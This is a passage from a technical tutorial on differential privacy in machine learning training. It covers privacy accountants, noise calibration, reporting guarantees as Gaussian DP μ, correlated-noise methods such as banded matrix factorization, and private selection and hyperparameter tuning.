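The remaining error comes from rounding the losses to a grid. If the grid spacing is 0.0001 and the program rounds every loss up, it adds about 0.00005 per step, or 0.05 over 1,000 steps. Rounding up overstates the loss, so the reported ε is a true upper limit. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) also calculates an optimistic version that understates the loss, and uses the gap between the two to measure how much of the reported ε is rounding error. The connect-the-dots method reduces the error by splitting the probability of each value between its two neighbouring grid points in a way that keeps the average likelihood ratio the same, so the errors mostly cancel.

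Bok found that Rényi accounting can give a smaller ε than an accountant that tracks the full distribution when training uses fixed-size batches under the replace-one relation. In this case, no single pair of worst-case output distributions covers every ε. One pair is worst for outputs that favour the true dataset, and another for outputs that favour its neighbour. An accountant that tracks the full distribution has to combine them into an artificial pair that is as bad as both, which overstates the privacy loss at every step. A Rényi accountant only needs a pair that is worst at one order, so it can use a less extreme one. It gave the lower total in a range of training settings, though not in all of them. A developer using this setup can run both accountants and report the smaller ε.

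### What random batches change

If each of the 1,000 counts used a secret random 1% of the patients, μ would fall by a factor of about 100, to 0.0063, and ε would fall to about 0.02. This simple calculation works only because σ is so large. In training, sampling lets developers use a much smaller σ, and the privacy loss of a step then no longer follows a bell curve.

Suppose σ = 1 and the sampling rate is 1%. Without the target, a step's output (projected onto the target's gradient and rescaled) is a standard normal number x. With the target, there is a 1% chance that its centre shifts to 1. The privacy loss is therefore ln(0.99 + 0.01 · e^(x − 1/2)). It is −0.004 for x = 0, 0.28 for x = 4 and 1.23 for x = 6, so most steps reveal almost nothing and a very few reveal a lot. The loss has a different distribution for adding an example than for removing one, so the accountant calculates ε for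 both cases and reports the larger.

Over many steps, the total loss does approach a bell curve. For T steps with sampling rate q, the limit is

μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, proved that random allocation has the same limit that earlier work had found for Poisson subsampling. They stress that the limit is not a guarantee for a finite run. For VaultGemma, the limit formula gives μ ≈ 0.047, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.26 at Google's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas Google reported ε = 2.0. At such a small δ, ε depends on the rare steps in which the noise leaves an example exposed. The formula averages these steps out, so reporting the limit as a guarantee would overstate the protection.

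### Accountants for random allocation

Under random allocation, the attacker does not know which step of an epoch used the target's example, so the likelihood ratio for the whole epoch is the average of the steps' ratios. An accountant therefore has to add ratios, whereas the standard Fourier method adds their logarithms.

Ratios are awkward to add on an evenly spaced grid because they vary so much. At σ = 0.5, a step's ratio is e^(2x − 2), which runs from 0.000006 at x = −5 to about 3,000 at x = 5. A grid fine enough for the smallest values and wide enough for the largest would be impractically big. Rényi accountants avoid the grid because Rényi divergences have exact formulas at whole-number orders from 2 up, but they lose accuracy in the conversion to (ε, δ). An earlier 2026 accountant by Feldman and Shenfeld used a grid whose spacing grows with the size of the ratio, and added every pair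 of grid points directly. Its results almost exactly match simulation, according to *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026), but halving its error roughly quadruples its running time.

The accountant that Feldman and Shenfeld published in October 2026 removes this bottleneck. It divides the range of ratios into bands, each ending at twice its starting value, and spaces the grid points evenly within each band. To add two ratios from different bands, it moves the smaller one onto the coarser grid of the larger. This adds no error, because the sum has to go onto a grid at least that coarse anyway. The additions within a band can then use the fast Fourier transform. The accountant builds up the sum by doubling, from one step to two, four, eight and so on, so 1,000 steps take 14 additions of distributions. It uses connect-the-dots rounding throughout.

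In tests, the new accountant took at most 0.03 seconds to reach an accuracy that took the old one about 1,000 seconds. The gain matters most when the result has to go through thousands of further compositions, as in PREAMBLE, a method in which each user sends only a few randomly chosen blocks of a gradient. For PREAMBLE at a fixed noise level, the complete analysis took 0.06 seconds instead of about an hour, and the better accuracy lowered ε from 0.985 to 0.92.

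### Accounting by simulation

A developer can also estimate δ by Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws many outputs from the distribution with the target's example, calculates the privacy loss Z of each, and averages max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)). This works for any sampling scheme whose likelihood ratio the program can calculate.

Estimating δ by sampling takes a very large number of draws, because almost all of them contribute zero. For the 1,000 counts at ε = 2.92, only about 85 of ten million draws would have a loss above ε, and the estimate of δ would have a standard error of about 14%. Dong and Özgür put the number of draws needed at roughly ln(1/δ)/δ, up to a constant factor.

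Each draw can also take a lot of computation. If an example takes part in 30 of 1,172 steps, there are more than 10⁵⁹ possible patterns of use, and the likelihood ratio averages over all of them. Dong and Özgür calculate it by working through the steps one at a time and keeping a running total for each number of uses so far, which takes about 30 × 1,172 operations. They first apply a quicker upper bound that rules out nearly all the draws, then do the full calculation only for the few that could affect the result.

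A simulated δ is random and could be too low by chance, so it isn't a guarantee on its own. In a 2023 framework called estimate-verify-release, the developer proposes values of ε and δ, runs the simulation as a test, and releases the model only if the test accepts them. The test has a small, known probability of accepting a wrong claim, which is counted as part of the failure probability that δ already allows. In the original version, a failed test meant releasing nothing. Dong and Özgür use a newer version that avoids this and lets the developer adjust σ as part of the test.

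Feldman and Shenfeld point out two limits of simulation. It takes a lot of computation when δ is small and the developer wants high confidence. It also gives only ε and δ for one run, not the full loss distribution, so the result cannot be used in a larger calculation.

### Finding the σ that meets a target

Accountants calculate ε from σ, but a developer usually has a target ε and needs the smallest σ that meets it. Because ε falls as σ rises, the developer can find that σ by bisection, testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Suppose the hospital wants ε = 2 for its 1,000 counts. It has already found that σ = 50 is too small and that σ = 100 gives ε = 1.37, so the answer lies between them.

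| σ tried | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.87 | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | 2.28 | 62.5 to 75 |
| 68.75 | 2.06 | 68.75 to 75 |
| 71.875 | 1.96 | 68.75 to 71.875 |

The search settles at about 70.5. The program should return the upper end of the final range, because only that end is certain to meet the target. The search adds no privacy loss if the settings it uses, including the dataset size, are public.

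A looser accountant requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee. Steinke's simple formula, based on concentrated differential privacy, is σ² = 2k(ln(1/δ) + ε)/ε² for k releases. Here it gives σ = 88.9, which is 26% more than necessary.

With sampling, every trial is a full run of the accountant. Ertan and van Dijk timed the earlier accountant for random allocation at 6.5 minutes to 7.1 hours per run, on one processor core, for the σ values they used in training. They looked for a formula to replace the search. With M steps per epoch and E epochs, they proved that the accuracy of any membership inference attack, when members and non-members are equally common, is at most

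1/2 + 1/4 · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

The formula follows from the average squared likelihood ratio, which is easy to calculate for one epoch, and the values for successive epochs multiply together. Solving the formula for σ takes about a microsecond. For 1,000 steps per epoch, ten epochs and an attack accuracy of at most 55%, the formula gives σ = 0.79.

Calculating the exact limit on attack accuracy allowed a noise level, σ, 13% to 20% lower than the one given by the formula in the main experiments. Searching for this σ took about ten seconds, and proving that it meets the target took minutes. Models trained with it scored 0.43 to 2.38 percentage points higher than models trained with the formula's σ.

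However, an accuracy limit of 55% amounts to ε = 0 with δ = 0.1, and that δ is far too large. The formula is a good way to choose a starting value for σ, but the developer should still calculate ε at a small δ.

### Why a larger ε can mean more privacy

The same noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, so two values of ε are comparable only if δ is the same. Papers often set δ according to dataset size, so it differs from one model to the next. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares two Gaussian mechanisms. The first has ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to μ = 1.31, and the second has ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, or μ = 1.26. Despite its larger ε, the second adds slightly more noise and is more private against every attack. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its ε would be about 5.7.

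The table uses their conversions for Gaussian noise and shows the share of members that the best attack can find at a 1% false positive rate.

| ε | μ if δ = 10⁻⁵ | Members found | μ if δ = 10⁻⁹ | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.0% | 0.18 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.4% | 0.35 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 8.0% | 0.67 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.97 | 8.8% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 26% | 1.26 | 14% |

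A single (ε, δ) pair also makes the protection look much worse than it is. Gomez and colleagues studied an image classifier trained with σ = 9.4 for 2,000 steps, with a published guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone would allow an attack with a 10% false positive rate to find up to 99.95% of members. The exact calculation lowers that limit to 61%.

### Reporting μ

In a position paper accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ instead. The developer runs a numerical accountant to get the exact trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members at each false positive rate. A second program then finds the smallest μ whose curve never rises above the exact one. This μ is a true guarantee for the finished run, unlike the central-limit estimate.

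A quantity called regret measures how well μ fits the exact curve. It is the amount by which the exact curve would have to shift both down and left before it offered no more protection than the reported curve at any point. A regret of 1% means the reported μ overstates the best attack's advantage (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. For the image classifier, μ = 1.57 has a regret of 0.1%. The pair ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ has a regret of about 21%, and describing the run by ρ does no better. A μ of 2.702 also fits the US Census Bureau's system for the 2020 census well.

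The same curve limits other attacks. If an attacker who hasn't seen the model has a 1% chance of guessing a private attribute or reconstructing a record, μ = 1 limits the chance to 9.2% for an attacker who has seen it.

Gomez and colleagues argue that μ is a valid guarantee whatever the regret, so readers can compare two values of μ directly, while they cannot compare two values of ε without checking δ. This seems to answer the objection that reporting μ with its regret merely replaces one pair of numbers with another. A developer loses nothing by publishing μ next to ε and δ. Publishing σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps as well would let anyone recalculate the whole curve.

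### Where μ is a poor description

Kulynych's blog post about the proposal, *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, gives randomized response as an example of a mechanism that μ cannot describe precisely. For the survey with two coins, where ε = ln 3, the smallest valid μ is 1.35. That value would allow an attacker to find up to 16% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but the true limit is 3%. For mechanisms with pure differential privacy, ε is usually the better number to report.

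A mechanism that publishes someone's full record with probability δ has no finite μ, because a value drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves never reveals with certainty which curve it came from. A developer who knows only one (ε, δ) pair for a mechanism can't derive a μ from that pair, since the mechanism might be of this kind. For report-noisy-max, which adds noise to several scores and publishes only the name of the highest, nobody has yet found a general formula for the trade-off curve. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the curve, along with ε at a fixed δ.

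A single μ can also be a poor fit for private training. Their rule of thumb is that the regret stays below 1% if σ is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is well below that minimum. The squared-ratio argument of Ertan and van Dijk, adapted to Poisson subsampling, shows that the best attack on VaultGemma beats guessing by at most 2.3 percentage points. At a 1% false positive rate, it can therefore find at most 3.3% of the training sequences, less than half the 7.4% that ε = 2 allows. But a bell-curve guarantee that covers Google's reported pair needs μ ≈ 0.33, which would allow an advantage of 13 points. If the reported ε is close to the true one, the regret is at least 5%, because a single μ cannot describe both the small ordinary risk and the rare step that exposes an example.

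## Correlating the noise between training steps

Random batches strengthen the guarantee only if the developer controls which examples enter each batch, and that is not always possible. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe two cases where it isn't. In the first, a company trains a model on data that stay on people's phones. A phone usually takes part only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the available phones change with the time of day. The server therefore cannot draw phones uniformly from the whole population, and outsiders would find it hard to verify a claim that it had. In the second, data arrive as a stream whose content changes, such as hospital records as new illnesses emerge. A model that has to keep up must learn from the data in order, so the data cannot be shuffled.

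Without random sampling, DP-SGD loses a lot of accuracy at small and moderate ε. An alternative to sampling is to correlate the noise, so that each step cancels part of the noise that earlier steps added. Sharing noise between steps is safe here because the privacy proof treats the whole run as one large release.

### Noise in the running sums

With a fixed learning rate, the parameters after t steps equal the starting parameters minus the learning rate times the sum of the first t gradients. A method that estimates these running sums well therefore does not need accurate estimates of the individual gradients.

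Suppose the clipping norm is 1 and neighbouring datasets differ by blanking out one example. If every step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the whole run satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ, provided each example is used in exactly one step. But the noise accumulates in the running sum of gradients, where its variance in each coordinate grows from σ² after one step to 1,023σ² after 1,023 steps.

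Pillutla and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise at equal privacy on a toy problem with two parameters and 40 steps. Correlated noise raised the typical error of a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the typical error of the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

Theory suggests that cancellation helps most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If noise pushes the model up a steep slope, the next gradients push it back. In flat directions the gradients are too small to correct much, so independent noise accumulates. For linear regression, the extra loss from independent noise grows with the number of parameters, while with correlated noise it grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the effective dimension, which weights each direction by how steep the loss is along it. Models with many overlapping features can have an effective dimension far below their parameter count. This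 analysis leaves out clipping, so it describes the effect of the noise but not a fully private algorithm.

### The binary tree

Computer scientists devised the first method of this kind around 2010, for publishing running counts. It arranges the steps as the leaves of a binary tree. For 1,024 steps, the tree has 11 levels. The bottom level holds the 1,024 gradients, the next holds the 512 sums of neighbouring pairs, the next the 256 sums of four, and so on up to the sum of all 1,024. The program adds independent noise once to every total in the tree, then builds each running sum from as few of these noisy totals as possible. For example, it builds the sum of the first seven gradients from the total of steps 1 to 4, the total of steps 5 and 6, and the gradient from step 7.

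Each gradient appears in one total on each of the 11 levels, so blanking out an example changes 11 totals by at most 1 each, which gives a sensitivity of √11. To keep μ = 1/σ, the noise on every total must have variance 11σ².

The running sum is least accurate at step 1,023, where it uses ten totals because 1,023 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. Its noise has variance 10 × 11σ² = 110σ², compared with 1,023σ² for independent noise, so the standard deviation is 10.5σ instead of 32σ. The sum at step 1,024 uses only the total at the top of the tree, and the variance drops to 11σ². The gradient update at that step therefore subtracts the ten old noise values and adds a new one.

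The tree does worse at the start of a run. Its variance is 11σ² instead of σ² after step 1, and 66σ² instead of 63σ² after step 63. From step 64 on, its variance is always lower.

### Factoring the running-sum matrix

The tree is one member of a large family. Let G be a matrix with one gradient per row, and let A be the square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Then the rows of AG are the running sums. Choose two matrices B and C with A = BC. The program computes CG, adds a matrix Z of independent Gaussian noise, and multiplies the result by B:

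B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ = A(G + C⁻¹Z)

The expression on the right describes ordinary training with the noise C⁻¹Z added to the gradients. A developer can therefore adapt a DP-SGD program by changing only its noise.

The matrix C sets the sensitivity. Blanking out the example used in step j changes row j of G by a vector of length at most 1, so CG changes by at most the length of column j of C. The matrix B sets the error, because the noise in the running sum at step t is row t of BZ. At a fixed guarantee of μ = 1/σ, the variance of that running sum is

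σ² × (length of the longest column of C)² × (length of row t of B)²

Good choices of C lie between two extremes. At one extreme is DP-SGD, where C = I, the identity matrix. The columns of C have length 1, but B = A, and row t of A contains t ones, so the variance at step t is tσ². At the other extreme, C = A and B = I, which adds fresh noise to every running sum. The rows of B have length 1, but the first example affects all n sums, so the variance is nσ² at every step.

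A simple scheme cancels a fraction λ of the previous step's noise. The program adds z₁ in step 1, z₂ − λz₁ in step 2, z₃ − λz₂ in step 3, and so on. After t steps, the running sum contains z_t in full but only a fraction 1 − λ of each earlier noise value. With λ = 31/32 and 1,024 steps, the noise in the final sum has 1 + 1,023/1,024, or about 2, times the variance of a single z.

Cancellation requires each z to have a larger variance, because subtracting part of z₁ in step 2 reveals something about z₁, which was hiding the example in step 1. In the matrix C for this scheme, each column contains 1, λ, λ², λ³ and so on. The squares add up to about 1/(1 − λ²) = 16.25, so each z needs a variance of 16.25σ². The last running sum then has a variance of about 32.5σ².

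The table gives the variance of the worst running sum for 1,024 steps. Each example is used once, and every method has the same privacy guarantee. The figures come from the numerical comparisons of Pillutla and colleagues, except those for the tree and the one-step method.

| Method | Worst variance | What each step needs from earlier noise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (DP-SGD) | 1,024σ² | Nothing |
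| Binary tree | 110σ² | Up to 10 noise vectors |
| Cancelling 31/32 of the last noise | 32.5σ² | 1 noise vector |
| Buffered method with four buffers | 10.7σ² | 4 fading totals of past noise |
| Best possible factorization | 8.75σ² | Up to 1,023 noise vectors |

The basic tree beats the one-step method only in runs of roughly 100,000 steps or more. With the best factorization, the standard deviation of the noise in the worst sum grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the run from 1,024 to 2,048 steps raises it from 2.96σ to 3.18σ, compared with a rise from 32σ to 45σ for independent noise.

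The privacy calculation treats the gradients as fixed, but each gradient depends on the noisy model that earlier steps produced, so one example also influences every later gradient. Denisov and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with Gaussian noise, the same guarantee holds despite this dependence. The proof requires C to have zeros above its diagonal, so that no step depends on a future gradient. Pillutla and colleagues caution that this result does not hold for every noise distribution.

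### From DP-FTRL to Google's keyboard

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues applied the tree to neural networks in 2021 as DP-FTRL. FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", an older optimization method that computes each new model from the sum of all past gradients. When the parameters can take any value, it makes the same updates as gradient descent. Denisov and colleagues then replaced the tree with factorizations that a program finds by minimizing the error, and later papers extended these to training that uses each example several times.

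With independent noise, using an example twice raises the sensitivity by a factor of √2. With the one-step method at λ = 31/32, using an example in two consecutive steps nearly doubles the sensitivity, because its two contributions to CG almost coincide and add up. The program therefore has to limit how close together the uses of an example can be.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues introduced banded matrices for this purpose in 2023. A matrix C with b bands has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and the b − 1 diagonals below it, so each gradient affects at most b consecutive rows of CG. If at least b steps separate any two uses of an example, the affected rows never overlap, and using the example k times multiplies the sensitivity by exactly √k.

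This rule suits phones well because the server only has to make each phone wait at least b rounds before it joins again and cap the number of rounds it joins. The server doesn't have to show that it chose phones at random. The guarantee can cover everything a person has on the phone, because each phone combines its data into a single clipped update. Google has used correlated noise to train the next-word prediction models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues described in 2023. Google presented its first such model as the first production neural network trained directly on users' data with an announced differential privacy guarantee.

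Correlating the noise gives no advantage if every step uses the whole dataset. Each example then affects the gradient at every step, and Pillutla and colleagues prove that independent noise achieves the smallest possible worst-case error. For the same reason, the advantage shrinks as batches grow, so the method is most useful when limited computing power keeps batches small.

### The memory problem

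A noise vector is as large as a gradient, or 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Early methods for repeated use of the data stored as many vectors as there were steps. A matrix with b bands requires storing about b − 1 vectors, so 128 bands would take around 500 gigabytes. According to *DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 paper showed that the extra time is negligible with many processors and large batches, but the overhead remains substantial for large models on few processors.

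DP-λCGD uses the one-step method without storing the previous noise. A computer produces noise with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose small internal state determines everything it will output. DP-λCGD saves the state from the previous step, regenerates that step's noise to cancel part of it, and then draws fresh noise. The saved state must be kept as secret as a random seed. For the larger models tested, a training epoch took at most 2% longer than with DP-SGD. Storing the noise in the computer's main memory and copying it to the graphics processor took up to 78% longer. Regeneration does not work for ordinary banded matrices because the noise at each step depends on all the noise since step 1, so the program would have to replay the entire sequence.

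Kalinin and colleagues found that DP-λCGD was more accurate than DP-SGD and competitive with methods that store many more vectors. In some settings it was more accurate than factorizations with a smaller error in the running sums. The best λ depended on the model, the data and the batch size. The running-sum error is therefore useful for choosing a matrix, but it doesn't reliably predict accuracy.

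### Adding random batches

When the developer controls the batches, correlated noise and random sampling can be combined, but the usual proof no longer applies because accountants for DP-SGD add up the privacy losses of separate steps, which is valid only if the steps have independent noise.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues got around this in 2023 with cyclic Poisson sampling. The program splits the dataset into b fixed groups. Step 1 draws its batch at random from group 1, step 2 from group 2, and step b + 1 returns to group 1. With a b-banded matrix, the steps that could use a given example affect separate parts of the noisy output, so the run has the same guarantee as a DP-SGD run with b times fewer steps and a sampling rate b times higher. For 1,024 steps, four uses per example and 32 bands, the guarantee is that of 32 steps at a rate of 1/8 instead of 1,024 steps at a rate of 1/256. The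 higher rate weakens the privacy gained from sampling, because each batch comes from a smaller pool. The developer chooses b to balance this loss against better noise cancellation, and b = 1 gives DP-SGD.

Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Training with correlated noise and no sampling gave higher accuracy than DP-SGD with sampling for ε of 3 and above. Correlated noise with sampling gave higher accuracy than DP-SGD with sampling at every ε. The network had about half a million parameters and was trained with batches of 500. Larger models trained with batches of 65,536 reach much higher accuracy at the same ε, so the comparison shows the benefit of correlated noise when computing power is limited, not the highest accuracy reported.

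At small ε, the heavy noise makes privacy amplification by sampling very effective, so DP-SGD with sampling beats correlated noise without sampling. The best number of bands also falls as ε falls.

*Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) drops the fixed groups. Its method draws each batch by Poisson subsampling from the whole dataset, but skips any example used in the previous b − 1 steps. The traces still never overlap, and an attacker no longer knows in advance which steps could have used the target. Dong and Ganesh prove that the method matches cyclic Poisson sampling in the limit of very high noise and beats it in the limit of very low noise.

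In their experiments, their method did better at large ε and somewhat worse at small ε. They attribute the weaker results at small ε to the accounting, which estimates δ by simulation and includes a safety margin that requires extra noise. With that margin set to zero, their method did better at every ε.

The scheme also handles texts that belong to several people, such as papers with many authors. To protect a person's whole contribution, cyclic sampling would have to keep all of that person's texts in one group. A paper by two authors would then put everything else either author wrote in the same group, and shared papers could soon link most of the dataset. The scheme avoids this by skipping texts from people whose data was used recently. It gave a significant improvement in fine-tuning on arXiv papers.

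McKenna and Ganesh (2026), in *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, extended random allocation to banded matrices. In their best scheme, each example takes part in exactly K steps, chosen at random from all sets of K steps spaced at least b apart. Every example is therefore used equally often, which avoids the variation that weakens Poisson subsampling.

The table compares the methods for 1,024 steps, four uses per example, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The error is the root mean square of the noise in the running sums, per coordinate and divided by the number of uses. The figures for banded matrices follow from the results of McKenna and Ganesh, who did not include DP-SGD. The first row uses the exact Gaussian guarantee for four uses. The second row is a lower limit, because DP-SGD needs more noise than σ = 0.5. At that noise level, an attacker who answers "member" whenever any step's output exceeds 3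 would break the claimed guarantee.

| Noise | Batches | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Fixed order | 12.2 |
| Independent | Poisson subsampling | More than 2.8 |
| Banded | Fixed order | 1.74 |
| Banded | Cyclic Poisson | 1.44 |
| Banded | Cyclic groups with random allocation | 1.28 |
| Banded | Poisson with minimum separation | 0.99 |
| Banded | Random allocation with minimum separation | 0.91 |

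In this setting, banded noise in a fixed order already has a smaller error than DP-SGD with sampling, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The best combination has less than a third of DP-SGD's error. Part of the gain in the last two rows comes from choosing the matrix and the batch scheme together. The best matrix for random allocation with minimum separation had 128 bands, compared with 32 for the cyclic schemes, so it also needs about four times the memory.

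Across all the settings tested, the new scheme's error was 13% to 46% below that of cyclic Poisson sampling. The reduction was smallest for runs with many uses per example (13% with 16 uses) or a small ε (16% at ε = 1, compared with 42% at ε = 8).

McKenna and Ganesh also fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 80,000 medical texts from PubMed, training only a small set of added parameters. When every method used the same matrix, random allocation with minimum separation needed an ε 9% to 39% smaller than cyclic Poisson sampling to reach the same training loss. They also tested each method with its best matrix, using a version of the Adam optimizer that smooths the noisy gradients before estimating their size. The loss then rose almost exactly in line with the running-sum error. The match is weaker with standard Adam, which sets its step sizes from single gradients, because correlated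 noise makes those gradients less accurate.

The new scheme also relies on simulation. Certifying one value of σ at δ = 10⁻⁵ takes about 10.7 million simulated runs, and the search may try up to 50 values. Each value takes about 45 minutes on an ordinary processor, or about 14 seconds with McKenna and Ganesh's code for graphics processors.

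## Choosing settings, pooling votes and generating synthetic data

Adding noise works for counts and gradients because a slightly wrong number is still useful. It doesn't work when the output is a choice, such as which of three trained models to publish. The program can instead choose randomly, giving better options a higher probability.

### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar introduced the standard way to do this in 2007. Each option u gets a score from the private data, and Δ is the most that one person can change any score. The exponential mechanism picks u with probability proportional to

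exp(ε · score(u) / (2Δ))

Suppose a hospital tests three models on the records of 1,000 patients and counts the correct answers. One patient changes each count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. At ε = 0.1, a model's weight is exp(0.05 × score). Only the differences between scores matter, so the table gives each weight relative to the best model's.

| Model | Correct answers | Relative weight | Probability |
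|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 0.59 |
| B | 890 | e^−0.5 = 0.61 | 0.36 |
| C | 850 | e^−2.5 = 0.08 | 0.05 |

The hospital gets the best model only 59% of the time, but on average its chosen model gives six fewer correct answers per 1,000 than the best one. With 10,000 test patients and the same accuracies, the gaps between the scores would be ten times as large, and the mechanism would pick model A 99.3% of the time.

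One person's record changes an option's score by at most Δ, which multiplies its weight by at most e^(ε/2). The program divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which the same record can shrink by at most the same factor. The probability of any choice therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal leave out the 2 and state the guarantee as 2εΔ, which is the same rule with ε rescaled.

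For counts under add-or-remove, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Adding a patient can raise the three counts but never lower them, so each weight and the sum of the weights move in the same direction. The probabilities in the table actually satisfy ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the hospital could use exp(0.1 × score) and pick model A 73% of the time.

This ε covers only the 1,000 test patients. The training must provide a separate guarantee for the patients whose records it used. If the two groups don't overlap, the two values of ε don't need to be added, because only one applies to each patient.

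### Report-noisy-max and the sparse vector technique

Report-noisy-max does the same job by adding Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε to every score and publishing only the name of the candidate with the highest noisy score. The privacy loss is ε for the whole selection, whether there are three models or 3,000. Publishing the 3,000 noisy scores as well would add a privacy loss for each one. Extra candidates still reduce accuracy, because a poor one is more likely to win through a large noise value, but the typical error grows only with the logarithm of their number.

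Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* that the program can also publish the noisy gap between the winner and the runner-up without any additional privacy loss. An analyst who then measures the winning counts can use the gap to improve the accuracy of those measurements by up to 50%.

*Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* (2025) compares these methods with a cruder one that extends randomized response to k options. It picks the best option with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With the three models at ε = 0.1, it picks the best one 36% of the time, barely better than guessing, because it ignores how far behind the other models are.

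Sometimes the developer needs only the first option that passes a threshold, not the best one. For example, the training run described earlier stops once the model gets 900 of 1,000 validation patients right. The sparse vector technique hides each patient's effect on that decision. The program adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold of 900 once. After each epoch, it adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the count of correct predictions and reports only whether the result is above or below the noisy threshold. It stops the first time the result is above.

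The whole sequence of answers satisfies ε-differential privacy, however many of them are "below". Each count on D′ differs from its value on D by at most 1, so a run on D′ can give the same answers as a run on D if the noise shifts slightly. Raising the threshold noise by 1 keeps every "below", and raising the noise on the last count by 2 keeps the "above". With these scales, each shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they change it by a factor of at most e^ε.

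With ε = 1 and 50 epochs, the largest of the 50 noise values added to the counts is typically about 13, so training may stop when the model is about one percentage point short of its target. Under basic composition, publishing all 50 counts at a total of ε = 1 would require noise of scale 50 on each.

To continue after an "above" answer, the program has to draw a new threshold and use another ε of the privacy budget. Several published variants were claimed to avoid this privacy loss too. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) proved that these variants are not differentially private for any finite ε. A single shift of the threshold cannot protect both kinds of answer, because the threshold must be raised to preserve "below" answers and lowered to preserve "above" answers.

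### How a search for settings leaks

Developers must choose training settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. A bad choice can ruin a private model. In *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers models that keep adjusting to new data while in use, one method scored between 58% and 62% with many combinations of settings and below 10% with others. Developers therefore try many settings and keep the best.

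A common shortcut is to search for settings without privacy and then train once with DP-SGD at the best settings found. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, built an example in which the chosen setting leaks information about the training data. They fitted a simple classifier to 40 points and tuned one number, which controls how heavily the classifier penalizes mistakes. Without outliers, raising this number only lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers, the best value was about 8, so anyone who sees the published setting can infer whether the outliers were in the data. The example is contrived, and a single setting can carry little information, but no theorem limits the leak.

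If a developer trains several models privately and publishes the best one, counting the ε of only one run can understate the privacy loss. Suppose a training run gives a poor model with probability 3/4 if the target's record is in the data and 1/4 if it is not. One run then has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, as in the survey with two coins. If the developer trains ten times, the best model is poor only if all ten are, which happens with probability 5.6% with the target's record and about one in a million without it. The ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the total ε is ten times that of a single run. Basic composition, which adds up the ε of each run, can therefore be exact for a fixed number of runs.

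### Randomizing the number of trials

Liu and Talwar (2018) got around this in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* by making the number of runs random. After each run the program stops with probability γ, and when it stops it publishes the best model so far. With γ = 0.1 there are ten runs on average. In the example, the published model is now poor with probability 23% if the target's record is present and 3.2% if it is not, a ratio of about 7. A poor model no longer means that ten runs all failed, because there may have been only one.

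They proved that if each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 3ε, whatever the average number of runs. This holds only if the developer keeps the actual number secret. If a paper reports it, the 3ε guarantee no longer applies, and the privacy loss must be calculated as for a fixed number of runs.

If the developer knows in advance what score is good enough, the bound falls to 2ε. The program picks settings at random and trains until a run reaches the target score, then publishes that model. The probability of publishing a model y is

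Pr[one run gives y] / Pr[one run reaches the target]

One person's record changes the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). In this simple form, the search may never end if no setting can reach the target. Liu and Talwar also showed that the factor of 2 in the exponent is unavoidable for a method that assumes nothing about the training except that each run is private.

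Papernot and Steinke reached 2ε without a target score by drawing the number of runs from the logarithmic distribution, which favours small numbers more strongly. The drawback is that, with an average of ten runs, the search stops after a single run 27% of the time, compared with 10% for Liu and Talwar's rule.

They also extended the analysis to Rényi differential privacy, which suits DP-SGD better. The table applies their formulas to runs that each satisfy ρ = 0.1 in concentrated differential privacy, which converts to ε = 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. All figures use the simple conversion to ε.

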